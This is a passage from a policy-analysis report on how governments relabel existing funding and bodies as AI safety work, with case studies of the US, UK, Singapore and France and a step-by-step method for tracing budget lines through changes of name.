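An official could also defend the word "responsible" on legal grounds. The National AI Initiative Act of 2020 requires the institutes, whatever their subject, to address the ethical, societal, safety and security implications of AI research, so even a farming institute could reasonably be described as doing responsible AI research. But this duty predates the 2021 call, so it cannot make the May announcement a new commitment to safety. The duty also seems to have played only a small part in the competition. The six qualities that NSF wanted in every institute included ambitious basic research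 and the training of students, but not safety. NSF mentioned AI safety elsewhere in the call, as one of many subjects that count as AI research.

So the complaint against the statement is narrow. Officials could have answered it by saying that NSF had chosen seven institutes in a competition opened in 2021 and that they would receive $140 million over about five years. They could also have said that $20 million of this was for research on trustworthy AI.

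### The same program under other headings

The Trump administration had announced the first round in August 2020, and it is a close comparison because it also provided $140 million for seven institutes. USDA NIFA (2020), the Agriculture Department's research funder, put the amount at $20 million each. In *The Trump Administration Is Investing $1 Billion in Research Institutes*, the White House used a different heading for the institutes, "industries of the future", and counted them together with quantum research centers and private contributions to reach the billion. Officials did at least say that the $140 million was for five years.

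That first round included an institute at the University of Oklahoma for trustworthy AI in weather and climate research. In its 2020 statement, the administration named the university but mentioned only "forecasting prediction" among the research areas, and chose to talk about industry rather than trustworthy AI.

NSF did something similar in 2025, when it announced $100 million for five institutes and a central hub "to secure American leadership in AI" and said the investment aligned with the White House's new AI Action Plan. Smith (2025) reported the announcement on July 30 in *NSF & Private Partners Award $100M to National AI Research Institutes*. Three of the five institutes dated from 2020 and were receiving further awards. The other two, on new materials and on AI assistants, appear to come from a competition that NSF opened on August 1, 2023, under President Biden. In *National Artificial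 Intelligence (AI) Research Institutes* (2023), NSF had asked for an institute on materials and at least two under a theme called "Strengthening AI", with awards to start in fiscal 2025. That call also lists a total of $100 million, but for a different set of institutes, including some for astronomy, so the two figures do not refer to the same money.

Under "Strengthening AI", NSF required every applicant to work on alignment, meaning that AI systems should behave as people intend and society expects, and to plan rigorous tests of it. This was a clearer safety requirement than anything NSF had asked of five of the seven institutes in the 2023 announcement. Yet the 2025 release presents the assistants institute, led by Brown University, as a contribution to American leadership, though its one-sentence description includes the word "safer". A count of safety funding based on press release headings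 would therefore include the Minnesota institute, which works on farms and forests, and omit the Brown institute.

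## How an existing body becomes a safety institute, and whether its work changes

The seven institutes that the White House announced in 2023 were at least new organizations. A government can also designate an existing body as its national AI safety institute. The body keeps its staff and grant. Anyone who later compares countries' spending on safety institutes will probably count that grant as safety funding, although officials awarded it for something else.

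Singapore is the clearest case of an existing body becoming a safety institute. On May 22, 2024, it designated the Digital Trust Centre, a research center at Nanyang Technological University (NTU), as its AI Safety Institute. The center was almost two years old and had a grant of S$50 million, or about US$39 million. France grouped existing bodies under a new name, while the UK changed the purpose of a taskforce that had barely started.

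### One grant, announced twice

Singapore promised the money in July 2021, before any country had an AI safety institute. In *Keynote Address by Minister Josephine Teo at the ATxAI Conference* (2021), Teo, then minister for communications and information, announced "another $50 million over the next five years" to build up the country's capabilities in digital trust, by which she meant technology that lets people rely on online services. She then discussed AI as a separate subject, with its own guidelines and testing program. The funders were the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which develops and regulates the digital industries, and the National Research Foundation (IMDA, *Singapore to Invest S$50 Million Over Next Five Years*, 2021).

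The minister launched the Digital Trust Centre at the same conference the following June. Teo (2022), in *Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the ATxAI Conference*, reminded the audience of the earlier S$50 million and presented the center as the next step. A news report republished by EDB, Singapore's Economic Development Board, also connects the center to that funding. The amount, funders and purpose all match, so the center's funding is the same S$50 million. IMDA's *Singapore grows trust in the digital environment* (2022) places it within the larger budget of Research, Innovation and Enterprise 2025, the national research plan.

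| Date | Event | Money | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Pledge | S$50 million over five years | Privacy technology, digital identity, testing and assurance |
| June 2022 | Launch of the Digital Trust Centre | The same S$50 million | The same, plus trusted computation |
| October 2022 | Grant begins | The same S$50 million | Unchanged |
| May 2024 | Designation as AI Safety Institute | None announced | AI safety science, in addition to the earlier work |
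| 2026 | Institute in operation | The grant that began in October 2022 | Trust technologies, "including AI safety" |

Counted from the pledge, the five-year period would have ended in mid-2026. But the Digital Trust Centre's *About Us* describes the grant as a five-year investment starting October 1, 2022, so the money should last until about September 2027. Someone who recorded the pledge and the grant as separate entries would count the same S$50 million twice, for a total of S$100 million over six years.

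Neither funder has announced new money for the designation. NTU's *Digital Trust Center designated as Singapore's AI Safety Institute* (2024) gives the date and purpose in one sentence and mentions no funding. In 2026, the Digital Trust Centre's home page and the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *About Us* page still cite only the S$50 million grant from 2022. The institute may still cost extra, because IMDA, the government agency in charge of it, shares the technical work and may be paying some of its own staff from another budget.

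Two other sums are easy to mistake for the institute's money. Five days before the designation, Abdullah (2024), in *New centre to help S'pore fight online harms gets 50m funding*, reported on the Centre for Advanced Technologies in Online Safety, which deals with hate speech, misinformation and faked media. It also has "safety" in its name and also received S$50 million, but the center and its grant are separate from the institute's. The second sum is the S$1 billion that the government set aside in January 2026 for public AI research up to 2030, drawing on two national research plans (Lee, 2026, *Singapore to invest $1 billion over 5 years*). The Nation's *Singapore to put more than US$779 million into public AI research* (2026) lists responsible AI among the priorities. Some of that money may well reach the institute eventually, but the announcement is not evidence that any has.

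### What the Singapore institute does differently

The money therefore seems simply to have been relabeled, but it is less clear whether the work changed. A fair test would be to compare the center's staff, research agenda and published evaluations before and after May 2024.

AI was a fairly small part of the center's original agenda. According to IMDA's *About Trust Technologies*, the center's original subjects included privacy technology for sharing data and ways to evaluate whether AI systems are trustworthy. The designation added four research areas: testing AI models, designing and deploying them safely, reducing the risks of AI-generated content, and advising on policy. Testing clearly continues the earlier plans, but the other three areas go well beyond them.

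The Singapore AI Safety Institute's evaluations are better evidence of its work than a list of research areas, which takes little effort to write. It has studied with Korea's institute whether AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, leak data during routine work. With Canada's institute, it studied whether a language model used to grade other models' answers is consistent across languages. It also translated local safety tests with Japan's institute and took part in a joint exercise on how agents behave in several languages. The institute emphasizes language because some failures appear only outside English, so a model that seems safe to its developers may be less safe for many of its users.

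The plans that officials published in 2021 and 2022 include nothing like this. The institute also studies emotional dependence on AI and "cognitive offloading" (leaving one's thinking to a machine), which have little to do with digital identity.

Some of the testing might have happened without the new name. By June 2022 IMDA had released A.I. Verify, a toolkit that companies use to test their own AI systems, and IMDA said that the institute would build on the country's existing work in evaluation. An IMDA engineer who tested AI models before the designation could be doing much the same job today, with the results published under the institute's name. But Singapore would have found it harder to take part in the joint exercises without an institute of its own, because they are collaborations between national institutes.

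The center also continues its earlier work. It still lists the activities it announced in 2022: research grants, help turning research into products, a test environment for businesses with data-sharing problems, and the training of 100 researchers. A newer laboratory, run jointly with the payments company Ant International, develops privacy tools. Lam Kwok Yan, the executive director, has led the center since its launch. The center gives no headcount for the safety institute in describing itself, so the staffing part of the test cannot be completed.

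In terms of the four meanings of "new", Singapore has a new activity but, judging by published figures, no additional money. Unless IMDA is paying for the safety work separately, part of a fixed grant now goes to testing AI models instead of to other work, which officials have not identified.

### France's institute without a legal structure

On January 31, 2025, shortly before hosting an international AI summit, France launched the National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA). Campus France's *The French government creates a national institute to assess and secure AIs* (2025) reports that the institute is meant to bring together existing bodies "without creating a new legal structure". The members are ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, the computer science research institute; LNE, the national testing laboratory; and PEReN, a group of government experts on digital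 regulation. Two government offices lead it, one responsible for national security and the other for business.

An institute of this kind presumably cannot employ anyone or sign a contract in its own name. Its work is whatever its members do together, and INESIA's members had started well before it existed. Inria's *On the importance of a national AI strategy*, an interview with two of its staff, dates Inria's joint work with the other three bodies to more than a year before the launch, and its separate agreements with them to several years before. LNE (2025) introduced its role in INESIA by citing more than 15 years in AI measurement and over 1,500 evaluations of systems for language, images and robotics. That experience is a good reason to include the laboratory, but it would be a bad mistake to count those evaluations among the achievements of safety institutes.

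A smaller example shows how easily that could happen. On February 7, 2025, a week after INESIA's launch, French officials presented an analysis of the cybersecurity risks of AI systems. ANSSI lists Inria, LNE and PEReN among the participants, so all four members of INESIA were involved, along with other bodies such as the data protection authority. The participants had also consulted a number of public and private organizations. The analysis belongs in any account of French work on AI security, but it must have taken more than a week to produce, so INESIA's creation can't have caused it.

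France has also directed its work toward newer kinds of AI, but it decided to do so earlier. In May 2024 Inria and LNE agreed to set up a research program called AI Evaluation, partly to identify security risks and develop methods for evaluating general-purpose models (LNE, 2024). In September 2026 Inria launched a program with the same name. LaLIST's *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l'IA* (2026), a notice from a French scientific information service, gives its budget as €13.5 million and its purpose as evaluating the safety and reliability of increasingly complex AI systems.

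The 2026 program probably carries out the 2024 agreement, since they share a name, subject and leading institution. If so, France will gain new research, but under a plan that predates INESIA by eight months. The program is part of France 2030, a national investment plan that, according to LNE, also supports INESIA. Some of the same money may therefore fund both, so adding their funding together could count it twice.

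According to Campus France, INESIA was meant to let France "play a full role in the international network of AI Safety Institutes". *Pour une autorité française de l'IA*, a proposal from the Paris think tank Institut Montaigne, describes evaluation as a key tool for building global AI governance. A country that wants a say in that governance needs a body to represent it. France was already contributing, and Indiplomacy reports that it supplied cybersecurity datasets for a joint testing exercise led by Singapore, Japan and the UK.

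Coordination can be useful, since four bodies will waste less effort if they share tests. But so far the evidence shows existing experts working under a common name. A comparison of safety institutes that lists France next to the UK, with a founding date for each, makes them look much more alike than they are.

### The UK taskforce and its £100 million

The British government changed how it described the funding for its AI taskforce before it had spent much of it. In April 2023 Rishi Sunak's government announced an initial £100 million for the taskforce, which was to focus on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. The press release included a promise to help the country "build and adopt the next generation of safe AI", but the stated aims were mainly national capability and competitiveness. The money was meant for computing infrastructure and AI in public services,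 and ministers compared the new body to the taskforce that had bought Covid vaccines.

Seven weeks later, in a speech at London Tech Week, Sunak cited the same £100 million as proof that the UK was dedicating more money to AI safety than any other government. At the time, there was a strong case for calling this relabeling.

In June 2023 the UK government appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had publicly warned about the dangers of advanced AI, to lead its AI taskforce. In the taskforce's first progress report, published that September, Hogarth wrote that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had employed only one full-time researcher on the most advanced AI when he arrived. The taskforce then recruited specialists from universities and AI companies, and in November it became the AI Safety Institute. Under the plan published that month, the institute took over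 the safety research, while the work on public services and national capability stayed with the department.

By May 2024 the institute had more than 30 technical staff and had published tests of five language models. Its researchers examined whether the models could help with cyberattacks and how much information about dangerous chemistry and biology they could provide. They also found that users could get around the models' safeguards very easily. The researchers released Inspect, their software for running such tests, so that others could use it. The institute kept this work when officials renamed it the AI Security Institute in 2025.

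The UK passes every part of the before-and-after test, with new staff, a different agenda and evaluations that no British public body had published before. Sunak's description of the money was premature in June 2023 but largely accurate a year later. However, £100 million is a poor estimate of UK safety spending, because ministers originally set the sum for a wider purpose and the announcements do not separate safety research from other spending.

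### Whether researchers change direction

The UK hired staff for its institute, while Singapore and France started with people who already had other work. This matters because established scientists do not easily change topics. Myers's study of the US National Institutes of Health, cited earlier for the high cost of changing scientists' topics, examined calls for proposals on subjects the agency had chosen. Scientists were much more likely to apply when the subject was close to their existing work. However, more productive scientists tended to pursue these targeted grants, and their extra output may have more than made up for the extra cost.

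Myers studied American biomedical researchers who were deciding whether to apply for a grant. A designation is a weaker incentive than a grant because a new name alone brings researchers no money. If scientists need large grants to make small changes in direction, a designation without new funds should redirect very few established researchers, though it might still affect what they say about their work.

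On this reasoning, a designated institute should do best with safety work close to its old expertise, and Singapore partly fits. A data privacy specialist needs little retraining to study whether an AI agent leaks personal information, but to study emotional dependence on chatbots, the institute would probably need psychologists or a partner who employs them. LNE is in an easier position because it has tested language software for years, which makes testing general-purpose models a fairly natural step. This prediction is inferred from one study in another field, and nobody seems to have followed individual researchers through a designation.

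Hiring avoids the cost of retraining, but it can take researchers away from other safety work. If a government institute recruits someone who was already studying AI safety at a university, the country's safety research grows by less than the institute's headcount suggests. The move may still be worthwhile, for example if AI companies let government staff test models that outsiders cannot see.

Relabeled work is harder to detect than a move between jobs, because the researchers may sincerely believe the new description. On the Digital Trust Centre's website, a doctoral student who joined in 2022 writes that their work "broadly contributes to privacy consideration of Trusted AI". That could equally describe research on how AI models expose private data or privacy research that would have been the same if the center had never taken up AI safety. The testimonial doesn't settle which, and software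 that compares the wording of abstracts might not either, since it could misclassify new vocabulary as a new subject. Someone would have to read the thesis to see whether its methods or results depend on studying AI.

Real changes of direction can also be slow, as they were for the Dutch nanotechnology consortium. Anyone who checks a body's work in the month it is designated a safety institute will therefore find almost no change, whether or not the work changes later.

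### When a new name starts new safety work

A renamed body has started new safety work if it does something that it had not already planned and probably would not have done without the change. Both conditions are necessary. The French cybersecurity analysis does not meet the second, because its participants must have been working on it before INESIA existed. Singapore's tests with other national institutes and the UK's tests of leading models appear to meet both.

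The start date should then be when the first such work was done, or when the first people were hired to do it. For the UK that is the second half of 2023, some months after Sunak's speech. For Singapore it is sometime after May 2024. In France the clearest change of direction is the 2024 agreement between Inria and LNE. INESIA should get its own start date when its members produce something they could not have produced under their earlier agreements.

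The same rule limits how much of an old grant can count as safety funding. Singapore's grant had been running for almost 20 of its 60 months when the government designated the center. If the center spent evenly, it had used about S$16 million by then, leaving at most S$34 million for its time as also a safety institute. Research centers often spend slowly at first, so the remainder may have been larger. But it also pays for digital identity research and for businesses to try out data-sharing tools. Without a breakdown from the center, a table of new safety funding should list zero, with a note that an unknown part of an existing grant has changed purpose.

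The grant should run out in about September 2027. If Singapore renews it, the government will be deciding how much to give the center for the first time knowing that it is also a safety institute. A separate sum for AI safety would give outsiders a budget line to follow, which they don't have now.

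## How the safety label is removed

In 2025 the UK and US governments both removed "safety" from the names of their AI safety institutes, but both institutes kept testing AI models. Someone who adds up public safety funding by looking for "safety" in headings might record them as closed, so relabeling can make safety funding look smaller as well as larger.

Suppose a new government dislikes the name Secure and Trustworthy AI and changes the invented $40 million program's title to Resilient Software. Three things could then happen to the work:

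- The teams keep the whole $40 million and carry on with the same research. Only the name has changed.
- The agency drops $5 million of grants on whether AI models treat people fairly and keeps the other $35 million. The work has narrowed.
- The grants expire and the agency spends the money on something else. The work has ended.

A search for "trustworthy AI" finds nothing in any of these cases, though the correct figures are $40 million, $35 million and zero.

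### What happened to the two institutes

The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after an international AI summit in Paris. US Vice President Vance had told the summit that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", Axios reported that month.

The new name suits most of what the institute was already doing. A security agency could reasonably have run all the tests that the institute had published by May 2024, such as those on whether AI models could help with cyberattacks. The government said the renamed institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, which formally narrowed its remit. But the published tests had covered neither subject, so the institute's main work continued.

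The American change was more disruptive. In February 2025 the Trump administration was preparing mass dismissals of probationary employees, who are mostly recent hires with little job protection. Most people at the US AI Safety Institute were probationary because the institute was new. It was unclear at the time whether officials objected to the institute's subject or had picked the staff who were easiest to fire.

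In June the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Observers expected it to shift its focus from safety to speeding up AI development. But it kept evaluating models and published an assessment of the Chinese company DeepSeek, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. It also asked for public comment on how to deploy AI agents securely.

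A former senior Commerce official had told Axios that February that being "allergic" to the word safety might do no harm in the short term, but that losing sight of what the most powerful models can do would be dangerous. The center's evaluations suggest that the government kept track of at least some of what those models can do.

The US institute's work did not end, but it may have narrowed. An institute that loses experienced staff can do less even if its mandate stays the same. The center's leadership was also unsettled in spring 2026, when a new director reportedly lost the job after four days.

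### The $55 million for NIST

On January 23, 2026, President Trump signed the law that funds NIST, the center's parent agency, for fiscal 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of FY2027 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. Legislators tell agencies how to divide the money in a joint explanatory statement. According to the AI passage quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations*, NIST is to receive "no less than $55,000,000" for its "ongoing" AI research and measurement science, and "up to $10,000,000" is for expanding that work through the center.

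The $55 million is therefore a minimum, but the $10 million is a maximum, so NIST could give the center $4 million and still comply. The word "ongoing" also makes it hard to present the whole sum as new money, and the quoted passage does not mention safety.

Some readers restore the old safety label. *NIST Receives $55 Million for AI Safety Standards and Research* (Almeida, 2026) divides the sum into $10 million for the center and $45 million for other AI research, "including the AI Safety Institute's work". The institute is the same organization as the center, under its old name. An analyst who relied on this account could list that organization twice and count all $55 million as safety funding.

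NIST's earlier spending suggests that the $55 million mostly continues existing work. The National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026), the latest annual supplement to the president's budget, lists an estimated $47.1 million in 2025 NIST funding for work mainly about AI and another $8.4 million for AI work within other categories. The total of $55.5 million is almost exactly the minimum that Congress set for 2026. Congress may have defined AI research differently, so the match could be partly a coincidence.

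NIST also lacked a growing research budget that could pay for an expansion. According to NIST's *Budget Updates and Discussion* (2026), its research and development line fell from $857.2 million in 2025 to $843.9 million in 2026. The larger account containing this line grew only because Congress added $405.3 million for projects its members had chosen.

As the word "safety" was disappearing, the Trump administration requested $47.8 million for NIST's core AI work in 2026, about 1% more than the $47.1 million NIST was estimated to have in 2025. The request was 44% lower than the Biden administration's request of $84.8 million for 2025, but that earlier request included a $43.5 million increase for a new AI initiative, which Congress evidently never granted. The difference between the two requests is therefore not evidence that the change of name led to a large cut.

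### How officials rewrote the AI category

The budget supplement sorts federal computing research into 12 categories, one of which is AI. The category names are the same in the fiscal 2025 edition, published in November 2024, and the fiscal 2026 edition, published in May 2026, but officials rewrote the description of the AI category almost completely.

| Subject | Fiscal 2025 | Fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
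| Overall aim | "Responsible research" in AI | "High-impact research" to help achieve US "global dominance" |
| Basic methods | Fundamental approaches | Foundational methods |
| People and AI | More effective collaboration | Collaboration |
| Ethics | "Ethical, legal, and societal implications" | No equivalent |
| Safety | "Ensuring safety and security" | "AI security and resilience" |
| Data and testing | Training datasets and testing environments | High-quality datasets and test environments |
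| Evaluation | Standards and benchmarks | "U.S.-led" standards, benchmarks and evaluation frameworks |

Most of the research topics remain. Ethics is the clearest loss, although officials now want research on human-AI collaboration to protect "free speech and American values" and reduce AI's risks. The words "safety" and "responsible" do not appear in the 2026 account of AI research.

However, officials list research on the "interpretability, controllability, and steerability" of AI systems under the heading on security and resilience. Interpretability means understanding how a model produces its answers. Controllability and steerability concern people's ability to keep a system under control and direct what it does. These are among the central problems of technical AI safety, and none of them appears in the 2025 description of the category. The 2026 category therefore has a clearer place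 for this research than the 2025 one did, at least in the official descriptions.

Strictly speaking, security is about attackers, while safety also covers systems that cause harm without anyone tampering with them. Used in that sense, the new "security" heading would exclude many accidents and much research on AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. But officials seem to be using the word broadly, since a model can be hard to understand or control even when no attacker is involved.

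People who search budget documents by keyword would miss the research on controllability and find some misleading matches. In the 2026 supplement, officials want AI technologies to be "aligned with national priorities", which is unrelated to alignment in the safety sense. They also use "safety" repeatedly in the robotics category, mostly to mean the physical safety of people near machines.

Officials are open about the reason for the new wording. The 2026 edition states that categories may change to reflect "changing Administration priorities", among other reasons. Revising the categories to fit policy did not begin with the Trump administration. In the 2025 edition, the National Science and Technology Council described an annual review of the categories to keep up with research priorities and "policy needs". It also said the categories exist to make spending easier to follow from year to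 year. Following spending through the category descriptions is hard if each administration rewrites them.

### When less labeled research is more accurate

Dropping a label can also correct an overcount. The 2025 supplement has a heading for work that advances trustworthy AI and protects people's rights and safety. One example under it is a Navy project that uses machine learning to help communication networks adapt. The description doesn't mention rights or safety. If an analyst had counted the project as safety research because of the heading, removing the heading would make the total smaller and more accurate.

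A similar problem affects AI model testing at the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains US nuclear weapons. For 2025, the agency requested an additional $30 million to start building computing systems for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail or misbehave. The planned tests were described as "safety impacting". The 2026 edition lists the agency's whole AI line, without a safety label, at an estimated $79.9 million for 2025 and a proposed $82.3 million for 2026. The red-teaming probably continued, but the steady total doesn't prove it because the line also covers other AI work.

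Some safety research did end. DARPA completed both Assured Autonomy, its program on machines that learn, and GARD, its program on defending AI models against deception. Officials cited this as one reason DARPA's AI request for 2025 fell by $32.8 million. The Biden administration made that request while freely using the word "trustworthy", so a change of label cannot explain the fall. DARPA programs usually run for a fixed period, so someone tracking safety funding would need to check whether the agency started comparable work afterward.

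Conversely, a continuing program can appear to shrink because of the figures rather than the label. The 2026 supplement shows NSF's core AI funding falling by a quarter, from an estimated $549.4 million in 2025 to a proposed $412 million. But officials published the supplement in May 2026, four months after Congress had settled the 2026 budget and rejected most of the cuts proposed for science agencies, so the proposed figure was already out of date. Anyone who treated it as actual spending could wrongly conclude that a large amount of research had ended.

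### Model testing returns without the word "safety"

In May 2026 the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that let the center test their most advanced models. Officials had also renegotiated the agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI first signed in 2024, when the center was still the AI Safety Institute. The agreements let the government evaluate models before and after companies release them.

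Axios described the announcement as a sharp change from the White House's emphasis on rapid innovation and, in its headline, as a turn "toward safety". The officials it quotes did not use the word "safety". The department said the work would "advance the state of AI security", and the center's director, Chris Fall, spoke of measurement science and national security.

The wording may matter less than the tests themselves. Testing whether a model can help someone carry out a cyberattack is much the same work whether officials call it safety or security. But an agency that defines its task as national security may spend less time on harms that don't threaten the country as a whole. The department's promise to assess "frontier AI capabilities" is too general to show which harms the center will examine.

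Congress may soon change the center's name again. In February 2025, Representative Jay Obernolte planned to reintroduce a bill calling it the Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. On June 18, 2026, he introduced a different bill, the U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), whose stated purpose is to establish "a center on artificial intelligence". According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), the bill would rename the existing body the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which keeps the current initials. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0.

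The bill would authorize $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Congress would still have to appropriate the money, because an authorization only permits spending. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, said he supported a higher figure.

An analyst could reduce the undercount by searching for "security" as well as "safety". That would keep the UK institute in the total, but it would also add ordinary cybersecurity programs unless someone checked each one. Agencies proposed spending $502.9 million on cybersecurity and privacy research in 2026, far more than the center's budget.

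Even the broader search would miss the American center because its current name mentions only standards and innovation. If the bill passes, the center would reappear in the count in 2027. If Congress also appropriates the full $20 million, the analyst would record a new $20 million institution, even though the center dates from the Biden administration and had up to $10 million the year before.

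## How to trace a budget line through a change of name

An analyst could avoid recording the renamed American center as a new $20 million institution by looking up its old name and what Congress gave it the year before. The same check works for research programs but takes longer because their budgets are harder to find. The procedure has eight steps and ends in one of five verdicts.

### The eight steps

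1. Write down the claim, with its sum, period and baseline. If officials gave no baseline, note that too. DARPA told a Senate committee that AI Next, a campaign it had announced in September 2018, was "a multi-year investment of over $2 billion in new and existing programs". This claim has a sum but no fixed period or baseline, and DARPA was open about including older programs.

2. List the programs that the money covers. The list can be long, since DARPA said it had more than 39 programs trying to advance AI and more than 60 applying it. If officials won't name the programs, the trace stops here.

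3. Find each program's first call for proposals, then look for predecessors. NSF makes this easy by printing notes at the top of its calls. In its 2020 call for AI Research Institutes, NSF gives the number of the call it replaces and of the one that later replaced it, and lists which themes continued. It pays to go back more than one call. "Trustworthy AI" was a theme in 2019, was missing from the eight themes of 2020 and returned in 2021, so anyone who compared only the last two calls would think it was new.

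4. Find the program's budget line for at least two years before the change and two years after. Record whether each figure is a request, an enacted sum or an actual.

5. Restate the earlier years using the same list of programs. If a line now pays for two programs that used to have separate lines, add the two together in every year. Then adjust for inflation.

6. Compare the old and new descriptions, the conditions on awards and the people who hold the grants. A new condition, such as the alignment work that NSF required in part of its 2023 institutes call, is better evidence of change than a new adjective.

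7. Look for a sister line, meaning a neighboring line in the same budget, that shrank as this one grew. The money may have come from there.

8. Assign a verdict.

Someone with an hour should start with step 3, because a call for proposals that predates the claim is enough to show that the program isn't new.

The verdicts are:

- New: no earlier program paid for the work, and the first money falls within the period of the claim.
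- Expanded: an existing program does the same work with more money than its baseline, after inflation.
- Refocused: money from an existing program now pays for different work.
- Renamed only: the work and the money are about the same, and only the title or heading has changed.
- Undetermined: the available documents don't settle the question.

A program can be both expanded and refocused. Officials may also describe the same program as new in one year and again six years later, and those two claims can receive different verdicts.

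### Where to find the figures

For US defense research, the place to start is the Department of Defense's *Defense Budget Materials*, an index of budget documents by year going back to fiscal 1998. The preface to the department's *RDT&E Programs (R-1)* (2021) explains that the department sends Congress the R-1, a list of its research spending, with the president's budget and posts it online.

The R-1 is too coarse to trace most safety programs. Assured Autonomy, for example, was less than 5% of the R-1 line that contained it in the fiscal 2019 request. The program exhibits supporting the R-1 are more useful because they give a description, a plan and a dollar amount for each program, and usually a sentence explaining any increase or decrease.

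A budget exhibit presents the department's request. To see what Congress did with it, an analyst can use the Department of Defense's *Base for Reprogramming Actions*, whose columns run from the amount presented to Congress to the amount after Congress acted. It reports whole budget lines, so it will not always show what happened to one program within a line.

Civilian agencies publish budget justifications, which explain their requests to Congress and vary a lot in detail. The main sources for NSF's programs are its budget justification and its public database of awards.

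In the UK, departments present their spending plans to Parliament in Estimates and report their actual spending in their annual accounts. Both are usually too broad to show a single research program. Gateway to Research, a public database of grants, is better for steps 3 and 6. In the European Union, the main research fund is Horizon Europe, whose work programmes give the text and budget of each call for proposals. The CORDIS database lists the projects and their partners.

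### Assured Autonomy

In August 2017, DARPA announced a new research program on machines that learn. In 2024, the White House's science council included that program in what officials called a response to the 2023 strategic plan.

The money appears in an exhibit that DARPA publishes every year for a group of computing programs, and three editions cover the launch. DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (2017) came out in May 2017, three months before the announcement. The next edition, DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology*, dates from February 2018, and DARPA's *Information & Communications Technology* (2019) from March 2019. The two later editions give these sums for Assured Autonomy:

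| Edition | Fiscal 2017 | Fiscal 2018 | Fiscal 2019 | Fiscal 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018 | None | $14.7 million | $18.0 million (request) | Not covered |
| March 2019 | Not covered | $15.7 million | $17.5 million | $25.6 million (request) |

In February 2018 DARPA described Assured Autonomy as "an outgrowth from" Explainable Artificial Intelligence, a program to build AI systems that can give reasons for their conclusions. By March 2019 DARPA had dropped that phrase, so an analyst who started with the later description would see what looked like an ordinary new program, with no hint of a predecessor.

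DARPA evidently split its plans for Explainable AI among three programs. In May 2017, the plan for Explainable AI listed six items for fiscal 2018. Three were prototypes of AI systems that explain themselves, and a fourth was to ensure "predictable and trustable autonomous operations in uncertain and adversarial environments". By February 2018, the plan still included the prototypes but not the work on trustable operations. A new program, Assured Autonomy, had appeared, with the stated purpose of guaranteeing safety in uncertain environments. The last two items, on common sense and on teams of people and machines, were now listed almost word for word under a third program, Human-Machine Symbiosis.

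Between the two editions, DARPA also changed how it divided the surrounding project's 2018 budget, but left the total at $82.1 million.

| Program | Fiscal 2018 plan in May 2017 | Fiscal 2018 plan in February 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable AI | $23.8 million | $18.4 million | −$5.4 million |
| DEFT (extracting information from text) | $9.4 million | $3.0 million | −$6.4 million |
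| AIDA (interpreting conflicting information) | $17.3 million | $17.3 million | None |
| Everything else, including Assured Autonomy | $31.6 million | $43.4 million | +$11.8 million |
| Whole project | $82.1 million | $82.1 million | None |

Explainable AI and DEFT together lost $11.8 million, 80% of Assured Autonomy's first budget of $14.7 million. The other $2.9 million probably came from a program on translating rare languages, the only other item left in the "everything else" row by February 2018.

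Assured Autonomy was not existing funding under a new name. Explainable AI lost only part of its planned growth, and its budget still rose from $11.1 million in 2017 to a revised $18.4 million. DEFT lost existing funding, but it was about to finish anyway.

Step 5 gives the same answer. Explainable AI and Assured Autonomy together total $11.1 million for 2017, $33.1 million for 2018 and a requested $40.0 million for 2019. Spending on the original program and its offshoot was therefore set to more than triple in two years, although Assured Autonomy's own line exaggerates the growth because it starts from zero.

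The analyst also has to decide whether to include DEFT in that sum. With DEFT included, the total rises from $24.7 million to $40.0 million over the two years, an increase of 62%. But DEFT was about understanding text, and DARPA names AIDA as the program that built on its technology. DEFT helped pay for Assured Autonomy but was not its research predecessor, so a measure of growth in safety work should leave it out. Analysts who want to know what DARPA gave up to start Assured Autonomy should include it.

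The program in DARPA's August 2017 claim counts as "new" because it had its own call for proposals, its own budget and a technical aim that Explainable AI had only begun to plan for. However, it started within a funding total that DARPA had already requested.

The verdict on the 2024 claim is "renamed only". DARPA set the program's aim in its 2017 call for proposals, and DARPA's *Progressing Towards Assuredly Safer Autonomous Systems* (2020) and a Pentagon notice of May 2022 both describe the same aim. Nothing in these descriptions suggests that the 2023 plan changed the work. The program kept its title throughout, and only the heading above it was new.

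Assured Autonomy may have received less than the $25.6 million requested for 2020. HigherGov's *Information & Communications Technology*, a compilation of yearly totals, shows that DARPA recorded $416.9 million that year for the whole group of computing programs, 6% less than the $442.6 million it had requested.

### When the project around a program changes its name

The project that contains Assured Autonomy also changed its title, from "Language Understanding and Symbiotic Automation" in February 2018 to "Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis" by March 2019. An analyst who searched project titles for "artificial intelligence" would find nothing in the earlier edition and a request for $161.2 million in the later one.

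The project kept its code, IT-04, so its funding is simple to compare from year to year. Under that code, DARPA had $69.2 million in 2018 and $96.9 million in 2019, and its request for 2020 was $64.3 million, or 66%, higher than the 2019 figure. DARPA attributes the increase to new AI programs. Three programs that would start in 2020 account for $63.7 million.

At the same time, the budget for a neighboring project on computer hardware would fall by $29.6 million as one radio program finished and another wound down. The requested increase for the whole group of programs was therefore only $37.6 million. The AI project itself was growing by two-thirds, partly in place of other research.

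### How much a shrinking neighbor proves

*Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu, 2021) applies step 7 to company accounts. It studies a tax cut for companies whose research spending passed a set share of their sales. Many companies reported just enough research spending to qualify. At the threshold, their other administrative expenses dropped as their reported research spending rose, which suggests that they had relabeled ordinary costs as research. The paper estimates that relabeling accounted for about 24% of reported research spending.

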